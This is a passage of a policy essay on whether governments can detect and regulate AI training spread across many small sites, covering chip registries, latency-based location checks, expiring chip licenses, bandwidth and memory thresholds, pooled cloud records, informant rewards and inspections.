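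The question is still hypothetical, since no documented decentralized run has come near the threshold. Even a covered organizer would probably avoid the additional duties in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that figure, but the law defines affiliates by control, and independent peers who can leave at any time don't obviously qualify. A state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which gives the legislature a regular opportunity to close such gaps.

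Participants could also share liability after a model causes harm. For ordinary AI supply chains, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from US "superfund" rules on pollution, under which each contributor pays for its share of the cleanup unless it can show that it owes less. This approach would partly suit a Gauntlet run, because the validators publish every peer's score on the blockchain. Courts would still have to identify the peers, and they might find it unfair to charge someone who supplied computing power but had no say in the model's design or release.

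### Models that no participant holds in full

Pluralis wants to build models whose complete weights no participant holds. Pipeline parallelism makes this possible because each machine needs only its own stage of the model. If nobody ever gathers all the stages, the model can run only on the network, and the participants can charge for its use and share the income, which they couldn't do for long if anyone could copy the model. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) describes the company's broader goal as an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the large AI companies, with each model governed through the network's own rules.

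Splitting up the model doesn't by itself protect the weights. In a network with 16 stages, a person who kept rejoining under new names and received a random stage each time would need about 54 attempts on average to collect all 16. The network could prevent this by regularly making matching changes to neighboring stages. One stage multiplies its output by a matrix, and the next multiplies its input by the inverse matrix. The model's answers stay the same, but a stage copied before a change doesn't work with a neighbor copied after it. These changes don't stop someone who controls a machine in every stage at the same time. Pluralis was probably in that position during the Pluralis-8B run, since it apparently supplied most of the computing power.

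In one respect, authorities could stop such a model more easily than a published one. No copies would circulate outside the network. The model would fail if every machine holding a particular stage went offline, so authorities would need to reach only the holders of one stage, unless someone had kept a backup.

Assigning responsibility would be harder. No participant could hand the model over for testing. When it is unclear who modified a model, the European Commission's guidelines suggest looking at who controls its weights, but here no individual would control them. The open-source exemption wouldn't apply because it requires public weights, so the provider would owe full documentation, even though it might be just a changing group of token holders. For now, Pluralis develops the software and organizes the runs, so a regulator would start with the company.

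## Can regulators track chips instead of buildings?

Spreading a training run across many sites never reduces the number of chips it needs. By Epoch AI's rule for lost efficiency, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 66,000 H100s at sites of 1,000 chips each, compared with 29,000 at a single site. So an operator who makes the buildings harder to find has to buy or rent more chips. A regulator who knew where all the chips were and who controlled them would notice an owner with 66,000, even if none of that owner's buildings stood out.

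Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an AI agreement into three jobs: preventing monitored chips from being used against the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail as sites get smaller, but they expect the other two jobs to stay feasible at any threshold, because inspectors would follow each chip from the factory. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, since so few factories can make these chips. A secret factory would be larger and easier to find than the small sites it supplied. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

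### A registry of owners

A chip registry would work much like a vehicle register. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that each entry contain a unique identifier such as a serial number, the company that bought the chip, and the place or country where it operates. A registry needs no new hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as a near-term option that takes engineering work but no fundamental research. Until one exists, investigators have to work from sales records and customs data.

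Resale makes a chip registry hard to keep accurate. A researcher told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, however often it is sold.

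*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company at the center of allegations that Nvidia chips were diverted to China. Megaspeed acquired billions of dollars' worth of chips without an export license because it was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. A registry of every chip transfer could have exposed those sales if the sellers had reported them truthfully.

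Sales reports leave out smuggled chips. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips are about as fast as H100s, they are enough for 15 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP at central sites, or six if each run is spread across scattered sites of 1,000 chips each.

A registry also works better against one large owner than against many small ones. Covenant-72B's peers needed only eight chips each, so their entries would look unremarkable. A registry can show a regulator which owners to question, but not how they use their chips. A company with 66,000 chips may simply have a lot of customers.

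### Measuring distance with a signal

Location verification would let a regulator check the registry's entries without visiting every site. Satellite positioning is a poor tool for this, because GPS signals don't reliably reach chips inside data centers and a cheat can fake them with about $200 of equipment. The more promising method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number.
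2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends the result back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip answered, and records the time between sending and receiving.

According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, a signal in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 × t/2 = 100t kilometers away. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look farther away. Nothing can make the signal arrive sooner, and a computer closer to the landmark can't answer for the chip without the chip's key.

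Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in Singapore, where there is a landmark. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers away. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light, so a cautious regulator would allow 150 kilometers per millisecond instead of 100.

| Reply time | Greatest distance over fiber | Greatest distance at full light speed | Could the chip be in China? |
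|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only with a radio link most of the way |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

An honest owner's chip could also reply slowly, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Landmarks therefore have to be fairly close to the chips. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area further, but IAPS puts the precision at only 10 to 1,000 kilometers. That is often enough to identify the country, but not to tell whether 1,000 chips are in one hall or in 60 rented rooms around the same city, so it doesn't help a regulator enforce a cluster threshold.

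IAPS warns that a well-equipped cheater could use dark fiber, private cable that avoids the internet's detours and queues. If ordinary traffic in a region moves at half the speed of a direct fiber link, a regulator might interpret a 10-millisecond reply as a distance of 500 kilometers, when a chip on dark fiber could be 1,000 kilometers away. The strict limit from the formula still holds, so dark fiber can mislead only a regulator who assumes ordinary delays to get a more precise estimate.

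### How close location checks are to use

The H100 already has the security features that these checks need, and developers have demonstrated the checks on H100s using servers rented from Google, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* explains that the software measures delays in communication with Nvidia's own servers and that customers can choose whether to install it. Smugglers would therefore not install it.

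The industry has given mixed messages about making such checks compulsory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill containing them, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. The demonstrations and Nvidia's own product make the objection that the checks are infeasible look weak, although nobody has tried the checks on millions of chips whose owners want to cheat.

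Cost is not a serious obstacle either. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a later, much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or up to $12.5 million a year. Even that maximum is only around 1% of the hardware cost of a single 10^26 FLOP training run, which would need 29,000 H100s costing roughly $1.5 billion with their servers and networking.

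CSET compared timing checks with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips. Only timing checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any of them. It still concludes that location verification has significant shortcomings that policymakers have largely overlooked, and values it mainly for producing leads and making smuggling more expensive.

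It is hard for a regulator to know why a chip never responds to location checks. Some legitimate data centers have no internet connection for security reasons, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory checks, proposes on-site audits for them. Machines in a distributed run do have to communicate, but the operator can let the training data through and block the landmark's messages. A failure to respond is suspicious, and IAPS lists it among the signs a regulator should follow up. But broken and discarded chips also stop responding, and if a chip has been moved, the regulator has only its last known position.

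### Licenses that expire

A chip that fails a location check keeps working unless something switches it off. Under an expiring license, a chip would run only for a set time or a set number of operations before its owner needed a new authorization. A regulator could refuse to reauthorize chips that were missing or in a forbidden country.

The most detailed design in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. To renew it, the block generates a random number, the licensing authority signs a license containing that number, and the block checks the signature. The number is new each time, so an owner can't reuse an old license. If the allowance runs out, the block stops the part of the chip it controls, and the chip no longer functions. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors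 each would add only 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. A milder scheme would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

Licenses that count operations suit decentralized training particularly well, because an operator training a model with 10^26 FLOP would have to request allowances for that many operations whether the chips were in one building or a thousand. The authority could add up the requests if it knew which owners were working together. However, it couldn't tell from the count alone whether they were using the chips to train a model or to answer users' questions.

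No chip with such a system exists. H100s do have counters that track their operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and owners can tamper with them through the firmware. They might be adequate for monitoring a cooperative cloud company, but not an owner determined to cheat. One estimate is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the firms started now, licensing would become effective between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

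The politics may take longer. Whoever signs the licenses could disable data centers in other countries, and few governments would accept that from a rival. Some designs would require approval from several governments, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Nvidia has publicly opposed "kill switches" in its chips.

### Do limits on chip-to-chip links matter?

Another proposal is to let people own many chips but try to stop them from combining the chips into a large cluster. Each chip could exchange data at full speed with chips in its approved group, or pod, but at less than 1 gigabyte per second with any chip outside it. The idea came from a request for comment by BIS, the agency that administers US export controls.

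A limit of one gigabyte per second (8 Gbit/s) would seriously hinder ordinary training but would barely affect low-communication training. The links between regions in Google DeepMind's run across the United States carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, so if the limit applied to each chip separately, a single chip could carry that traffic. The limit might not stop ordinary data-parallel training between pods either. In the simulation for Streaming DiLoCo, training a model with 100 billion weights this way needed 391 Gbit/s between two sites, which 49 chips could send together.

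The limit would matter more if the pods were too small to hold a replica. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for the full training state of a model with about 53 billion weights. To train a larger model, an operator would need to split each replica across several pods using pipeline parallelism. Macrocosmos did this with its 100-billion-weight Orion model over links of about 1 Gbit/s, well below the limit, and reached roughly half the speed of a data center. So small pods would make large runs slower and perhaps worse, but would not prevent them.

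A limit low enough to hinder scattered training would also slow ordinary work. In a full round of the Covenant-72B run, each peer of eight chips downloaded about 38 gigabytes in 21 minutes. That averages 240 Mbit/s, or 30 Mbit/s per chip, less than 1/250 of the proposed limit. With a limit of 30 Mbit/s per chip, copying INTELLECT-2's 62 gigabytes of weights onto eight chips would take over half an hour. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published analysis of what limit would stop frontier training and still permit legitimate scientific computing. No chips with such limits built in exist either. Of the four mechanisms, this one is the least useful against scattered training.

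### Chips already sold and gaming cards

Expiring licenses and built-in link limits require new chips, so they would not affect the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. A registry could include existing chips if their owners declared them. Location checks could be added to some existing chips through a firmware or software update, depending on the chips' age. The Mainstream's *Nvidia prepares new security system to verify real world GPU locations* reported that Nvidia planned to start with its newest generation, Blackwell, and was still studying how to include earlier ones. A regulator can also demand updates only from owners it knows about, and their chips are the least likely to be missing.

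Koopmanschap and Barten think the owners of about a million chips might stay unknown. If those chips ran at H100 speed, they could supply 34 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, with each run at a single site. If tracking kept every new chip under control, this hidden stock could only shrink as chips wore out. But better algorithms would make the remaining chips more useful. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, half of the hidden chips could wear out in two years and the rest could still do the work of 4.5 million chips today. The hidden chips would therefore remain dangerous for years after tracking began.

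Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards from their analysis, as does nearly all of the discussion above. Home users have contributed little computing power to training so far. Even at its peak, the volunteer computing network Folding@home could have supplied only about a fifth of the computation for a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days. Not tracking gaming cards would leave a small gap at that threshold and a much larger one at 10^24 FLOP. Closing the gap would require registering hardware in millions of homes.

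### Bills before Congress

Foster co-sponsored the Chip Security Act. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 to fight smuggling, and it would cover the high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported or transferred abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that timing checks are only one of several acceptable mechanisms. Periodic audits would also count, and according to Newsroom America, a company's own statement would too.

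The bill would do little about distributed training. It doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where much of the world's AI computing takes place. Abroad, it would require checks on whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, and a company could pass those checks at ten permitted sites while using all ten for one undeclared training run. The landmarks and records set up for exported chips would still be useful, because a later law could apply them to other chips.

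Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. McGuire says another would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and expects all three to pass by the end of the year. The third is probably the Chip Security Act, which was one of three candidates in November. A separate Senate proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give people who report smuggling a share of the resulting fines.

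### The rule on renting chips

The November 2026 US rule on remote access covers rented computing power, which neither satellites nor location checks can trace to a customer. It requires a license to provide computing power to Chinese companies, companies headquartered in Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, and their subsidiaries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also applies to chips already abroad if their owner starts serving such a customer. Data centers that served these customers before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face export restrictions. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

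Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" computing as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 15,800 units, and the threshold is about 760 H100s. In 100 days, 760 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3 took. The threshold is more than a hundred times lower than the one in Executive Order 14110, but it covers far fewer customers.

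The rule also counts chips across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. A cloud company therefore can't stay below the threshold just by splitting a Chinese customer's chips among its connected sites, as it could under the revoked order.

A customer who rents from unrelated firms is harder to catch. A run of 10^26 FLOP could be split across 38 data centers just below the threshold, or about 90 after efficiency losses. Once the customer connects them for training, they might well meet the definition of linked data centers. But the license requirement depends on what the company supplying the chips knows, and each firm would know only about its own part. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how sites are added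 up as key issues.

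## What can lower thresholds, inspections, informants and network monitoring add?

When a customer splits a training run between unrelated cloud firms, no single firm's records show the whole run. Governments could fix this, and take several other measures, without waiting for new chips. These measures rely on business records, what employees know and what inspectors can see, so they would also work with the millions of chips already in use.

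### Pooling the records of cloud firms

Some proposals would make cloud firms "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" of AI rules, as quoted in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). To detect compute structuring, in which a customer splits work among firms to stay under a threshold, the firms would have to report to one body that adds up each customer's total.

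That body wouldn't need data on every customer. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. Divided among 100 firms, that is 700,000 hours each, or $1.4 million at the $2 an hour that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* assumes. If firms reported only customers who rented more than 100,000 hours, all 100 would report the run's operator, while students and small companies would stay out of the records. Firms would also have to check who ultimately owns each customer, or the operator could rent under 100 different names.

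A large total still doesn't prove that a customer is training a model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* warns that this defense against compute structuring fails if customers can pass training off as other work. Pooled records also miss anyone who owns chips or rents them in a country that doesn't take part.

### Lower cluster thresholds

A lower cluster threshold adds smaller sites to a register of owners. It doesn't help investigators find a hidden site, but it makes a violation easier to prove once they find one. With a threshold of 100 H100-equivalents, an undeclared hall of 1,000 chips would itself be a violation, whereas with a threshold of 100,000, investigators would have to prove that the hall belonged to something larger.

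To estimate what a very low threshold would cost an evader, Rahman simulated runs under the strictest proposal, in which every site has to stay below 16 H100-equivalents. Each run lasts up to two years over 100 Mbit/s connections:

| Training FLOP | Sites needed | Cost of hardware | Central run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
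| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first run slightly overshoots its target. If these estimates are roughly right, a threshold of 16 seriously hinders a run of 10^26 FLOP but barely hinders one of 10^24 FLOP, which is where Scher and colleagues want their ban to begin.

### A threshold on memory

According to Rahman, every cluster threshold enacted or proposed so far counts only computing speed. Rahman would add a limit on memory, because a site that has to hold a whole replica of a model can only train one that fits in its memory. Rahman's figures imply 14 to 16 bytes of memory for each weight.

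Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and can hold a model with about 91 billion weights. The older A100 has the same amount of memory but only about a third of the speed, so 50 A100s count as slightly less than 16 H100-equivalents. Yet they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory and can hold a model with about 240 billion weights. Under Rahman's proposal, a site would have to register if it exceeded 16 H100s in either speed or memory, so a site with 50 A100s would no longer be exempt.

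An operator limited to 91 billion weights can still run as many operations as before, but gets less from them. At the efficient ratio of 20 tokens per weight, a model of that size takes about 10^24 FLOP to train. Using 10^25 FLOP would mean training it on 18 trillion tokens, ten times the efficient amount. A model with 240 billion weights would use the same compute on 7 trillion tokens, about one and a half times its efficient amount.

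The operator could avoid the memory limit by using pipeline parallelism to split each replica between sites, but compressing the activations would reduce quality. Rahman estimates that the limit would require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half. Developers often train small models on extra text anyway, because small models are cheaper to run, so some of the loss may not matter to the operator. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that a memory limit might be sufficient, and that regulators could lower the cluster threshold if it wasn't. A lower threshold would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

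Rahman expects the memory limit to affect few uninvolved people, because research workstations and eight-chip servers with 640 gigabytes would fall below it. That is true of H100 servers, but Rahman also lists newer Nvidia chips with 192 gigabytes each. A server with eight of them has about 1,500 gigabytes and the speed of 18 H100s. A laboratory that bought one such server would exceed both limits, as would every peer in the Covenant-72B run. If the limits stayed fixed while chips improved, they would cover a growing number of ordinary buyers.

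### Following money and shipments

Even an operator whose data centers go unnoticed has to pay for the chips. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare these reports with customs data. If a region imported far more chips than its declared data centers could use, investigators would have a reason to look there.

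Governments already use reports from companies and checks on buyers to detect other crimes and control other goods. Banks in the United States file suspicious activity reports, and in the early 2010s one of these reports exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. The State Department checks foreign buyers of American military equipment before it grants a license, before shipment and after delivery.

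Rahman finds that for a run of 10^25 FLOP, hardware for sites linked at 100 Mbit/s costs about three times as much as hardware for a central cluster. The operator also needs space, power and an internet contract at every site. But each of the 34 sites in the table would cost only about $900,000, an unremarkable sum for a company or university to spend on computers. Investigators would have to discover that the 34 buyers were connected.

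Rahman considers spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars easy to detect when the buyer is a private organization in a market economy. That seems reasonable for runs above about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the $1.6 million spent on a run of 10^24 FLOP would probably go unnoticed. Smuggled chips could also go undetected because, as Barnett points out, they may leave no formal records. A government that runs its own customs service and banks can withhold their records from foreign investigators.

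### Paying informants

The people who buy, install and use the chips are also potential informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists who would know about a large undeclared collection of chips: AI engineers, the officials who ordered the project, builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, and employees in finance, procurement and legal departments. AI projects involve many people even when most of these groups aren't counted. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini.

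Rahman argues that a run spread over many sites is more exposed to informants than a central one, because hundreds of sites take more people to equip and maintain. If each person who knew about a run had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 40% with 50 people and more than 99% with 500.

The argument is stronger for buying and installing the equipment than for running it. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its hardware failed about once every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a site with 16 chips would have a failure about every 130 days, so one technician could look after many sites. Someone who only replaces broken servers may not know what they are for. The number of people with something to report therefore probably grows more slowly than the number of sites. The largest runs would still need a sizable crew, since 4,706 sites of this size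 would have about 36 failures a day in total.

Rewards make reports more likely. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It concludes that a whistleblower program works better if it pays informants, protects them, lets them stay anonymous, advises them before they report, and has enough staff and money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016, three people who had reported the bank Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' money received $83 million from a $415 million settlement.

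The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer the same 10% to 30% for reports of chip smuggling, according to *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026) and sent it to the House. The bill would not reward an engineer who revealed a secret training run on lawfully purchased chips, so Rahman proposes a parallel program for reports of unauthorized training.

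A share of the fine is also a weak incentive when fines are low. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would yield a reward of at most $300,000, and an AI researcher can have far more to lose. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe how Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticize the company.

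Sayidali and colleagues also point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations of the law. Since neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 has a cluster threshold, an employee who revealed a network of small sites might have no violation to report, unless the developer had also broken a rule on training. A cluster threshold would therefore help protect informants, even if few evaders obeyed it.

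### When the state is the employer

A government can staff a secret project with a few people it trusts, watch their communications and punish anyone who talks. If these measures lowered each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 0.01%, the chance that at least one of 500 people would report the project would be only 5%. A foreign government would also struggle to reach them with a reward program.

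*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a partial remedy. Under a treaty, each state would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. There, each employee could read what their employer had declared about their work and privately say whether it was true. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the state couldn't tell who had reported something. Guaranteeing asylum to informants and their families could also help, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

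But the state has to agree to these visits, and it could leave the secret project's staff off the list. Inspectors could check research publications and social media for people missing from the list, although this works poorly for technicians and guards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that it is unclear whether such incentives would overcome a major effort to ensure loyalty and keep employees from learning about each other's work. It also predicts that AI will take over some engineering work, which would leave fewer people who could report anything. The claim that more sites bring more risk of discovery therefore holds up well for companies and private groups but is doubtful for a determined state.

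### Inspections at short notice

Inspectors who enter a data center can count its chips, compare their serial numbers with a register, check for tampering and, if the rules allow, read the chips' activity logs. Nuclear arms control has well-established precedents for these checks. Under New START, the 2011 treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could make 18 on-site inspections a year to count warheads on missiles and weapons on bombers. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts numbered seals on containers of nuclear material to show whether anyone has opened them.

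Rahman says the two countries carried out 18 inspections every year from 2011 to 2022, but inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Wasil and colleagues, whom Rahman cites, give 18 only as the number the treaty provided for. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Rivals can therefore inspect each other's most sensitive weapons for years, but their access can end abruptly.

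New START inspectors visited declared bases, which makes the treaty a good model for checking registered data centers. Searching for unregistered ones would require something closer to the challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member state can demand one at short notice at any facility in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. But no member has demanded a challenge inspection, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, so nobody knows whether a host would comply.

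Random inspections would be unlikely to find a training run spread across many sites. If 66 sites of 1,000 chips each were hidden among 10,000 ordinary data centers, 18 random visits in a year would have an 11% chance of finding at least one of the 66. Inspectors need a lead from an informant, a bank or an intelligence agency, which an inspection can then confirm or refute.

Inspecting a single site successfully could reveal a lot about the rest of the network, through evidence on the site's machines. Inspectors would have to be allowed to examine the software, because counting chips wouldn't uncover this evidence. Rahman advises inspecting all suspected sites at once, since a training run can survive the loss of a few.

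### Watching or slowing the internet

A scattered run has to send data between its sites, so internet providers could look for telltale traffic patterns. Barnett lists this as a possible response but expects that competent adversaries might defeat it. Rahman is more pessimistic. Almost all internet traffic is encrypted, so a provider can see how much data moves and where it goes but can't read it. A low-communication run also doesn't move enough data to stand out from ordinary use. Rahman thinks the problem favors evaders, though further research might find a reliable method.

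Limiting connection speeds would hurt an evader more. In Rahman's simulation, the hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $31 million at 100 Mbit/s, $119 million at 30 Mbit/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s. However, small sites can be located among ordinary homes and businesses, so the limit would have to apply to everyone. The average American household connection downloads at 310 Mbit/s, so a cap of 10 Mbit/s would cut its speed by 97%.

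Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes a broader objection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the strongest skeptical position in the literature. In his view AI is "just distributed computing", so nobody could govern AI in general without controlling all distributed computing, and he considers that unrealistic. This is a strong argument against limits on everyone's internet connection, but a weaker one against informant programs and financial checks, which concern the buyers and users of specialized chips.

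### How Rahman rates the measures

Rahman rates how well each measure would work against private groups and against states, and how much it would burden people who have nothing to do with distributed training:

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Informant programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
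| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are judgments and don't come from the simulator. No measure is rated above medium against a state, and the medium rating for inspections presumably assumes that the state lets inspectors in. The memory threshold also looks more burdensome than Rahman suggests, because a single new server can now exceed it.

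The ratings treat each measure separately, but Rahman recommends combining them. Speed and memory thresholds force an evader to run more sites, which requires more purchases and more staff. Banks and informants then have more to report, and inspectors can use their reports to decide where to go. This works against a private group, which has to buy and hire in the open market, but a state can conceal its purchases, control its staff and refuse entry to inspectors.

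### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers the most systematic plan for combining such measures. It divides the task into four questions:

1. Did the declared computing take place as the state or company described it?
2. Did that computing follow the rules?
3. Are the known data centers also doing undeclared work?
4. Does anyone have hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips?

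A "layer" is a set of methods for answering all four questions. The plan has six layers that work largely independently, so one can catch what another misses. But within a layer, a violator will choose the weakest point. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden chips, the violator will hide chips, so the layer's real detection rate is 20%.

Distributed training mainly affects the fourth question. The plan already counts chips controlled by a single entity as one large cluster wherever they are, so splitting them between sites brings no legal advantage. A decentralized run with many independent owners fits this definition less well. The plan also treats satellite images and searches for hidden buildings only as supplements, because a violator could get around them.

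The paper distinguishes between runs on many small clusters of AI chips and runs on thousands of consumer devices:

| Layer | How it works | Many small clusters of AI chips | Thousands of consumer devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their work or refuse forbidden work | Can still work | Undermined |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | Can still work if inspectors track the chips | Undermined |
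| Physical sensors | Meters compare power use with the declared work | Can still work if inspectors track the chips | Undermined |
| Informants | Employees report violations | Can still work | Can still work |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Can still work | Can still work |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Can still work | Can still work |

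Taps and sensors can monitor only machines that inspectors know about. To deal with unknown machines, they rely on tracking each chip from the factory onward or on servers that block forbidden work. Neither method depends on the site's size, but both cover only specialized AI hardware, so neither would cover a network of consumer devices.

The three technical layers aren't ready. Skilled attackers have often defeated the existing security features in chips, and precise monitoring could require making and installing millions of sensors or taps, one for every chip. According to the paper, violators will probably be able to get around all three layers until researchers make substantial progress.

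The other three layers need little new technology. The paper argues that they would still work against even an extremely scattered training run, because such a run would probably involve many accomplices. However, informants and interviews are least reliable against a state that controls its staff. Interviewers can compare answers for contradictions, but scientists haven't shown that polygraphs reliably expose liars. The paper advises against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

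That leaves national intelligence as the only layer that doesn't need the suspected state's cooperation. In nuclear verification, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But few countries have strong intelligence services, and the others would have to trust findings they couldn't check.

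## How intrusive would monitoring have to become, and is that justified?

To find smaller training sites, a government has to collect information about more people, almost none of whom will ever train a large model. The number of people depends mainly on how little computing power it takes to train a dangerous model, because that determines the smallest site worth finding.

### How many people each regime would reach

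| What the government monitors | Who is affected | Rough number worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Giant campuses | Owners of sites above 100 megawatts | About 140 sites in 2023 |
| All data centers | Owners of sites above 0.1 megawatts | 10,000 to 30,000 sites |
| Every sizable stock of AI chips | Smaller companies and universities with 16 or more chips | At most 210,000 owners |
| Small firms and laboratories | Owners of a single eight-chip server | At most 425,000 owners |
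| Households | Anyone with a phone, computer or gaming card | Billions of devices |

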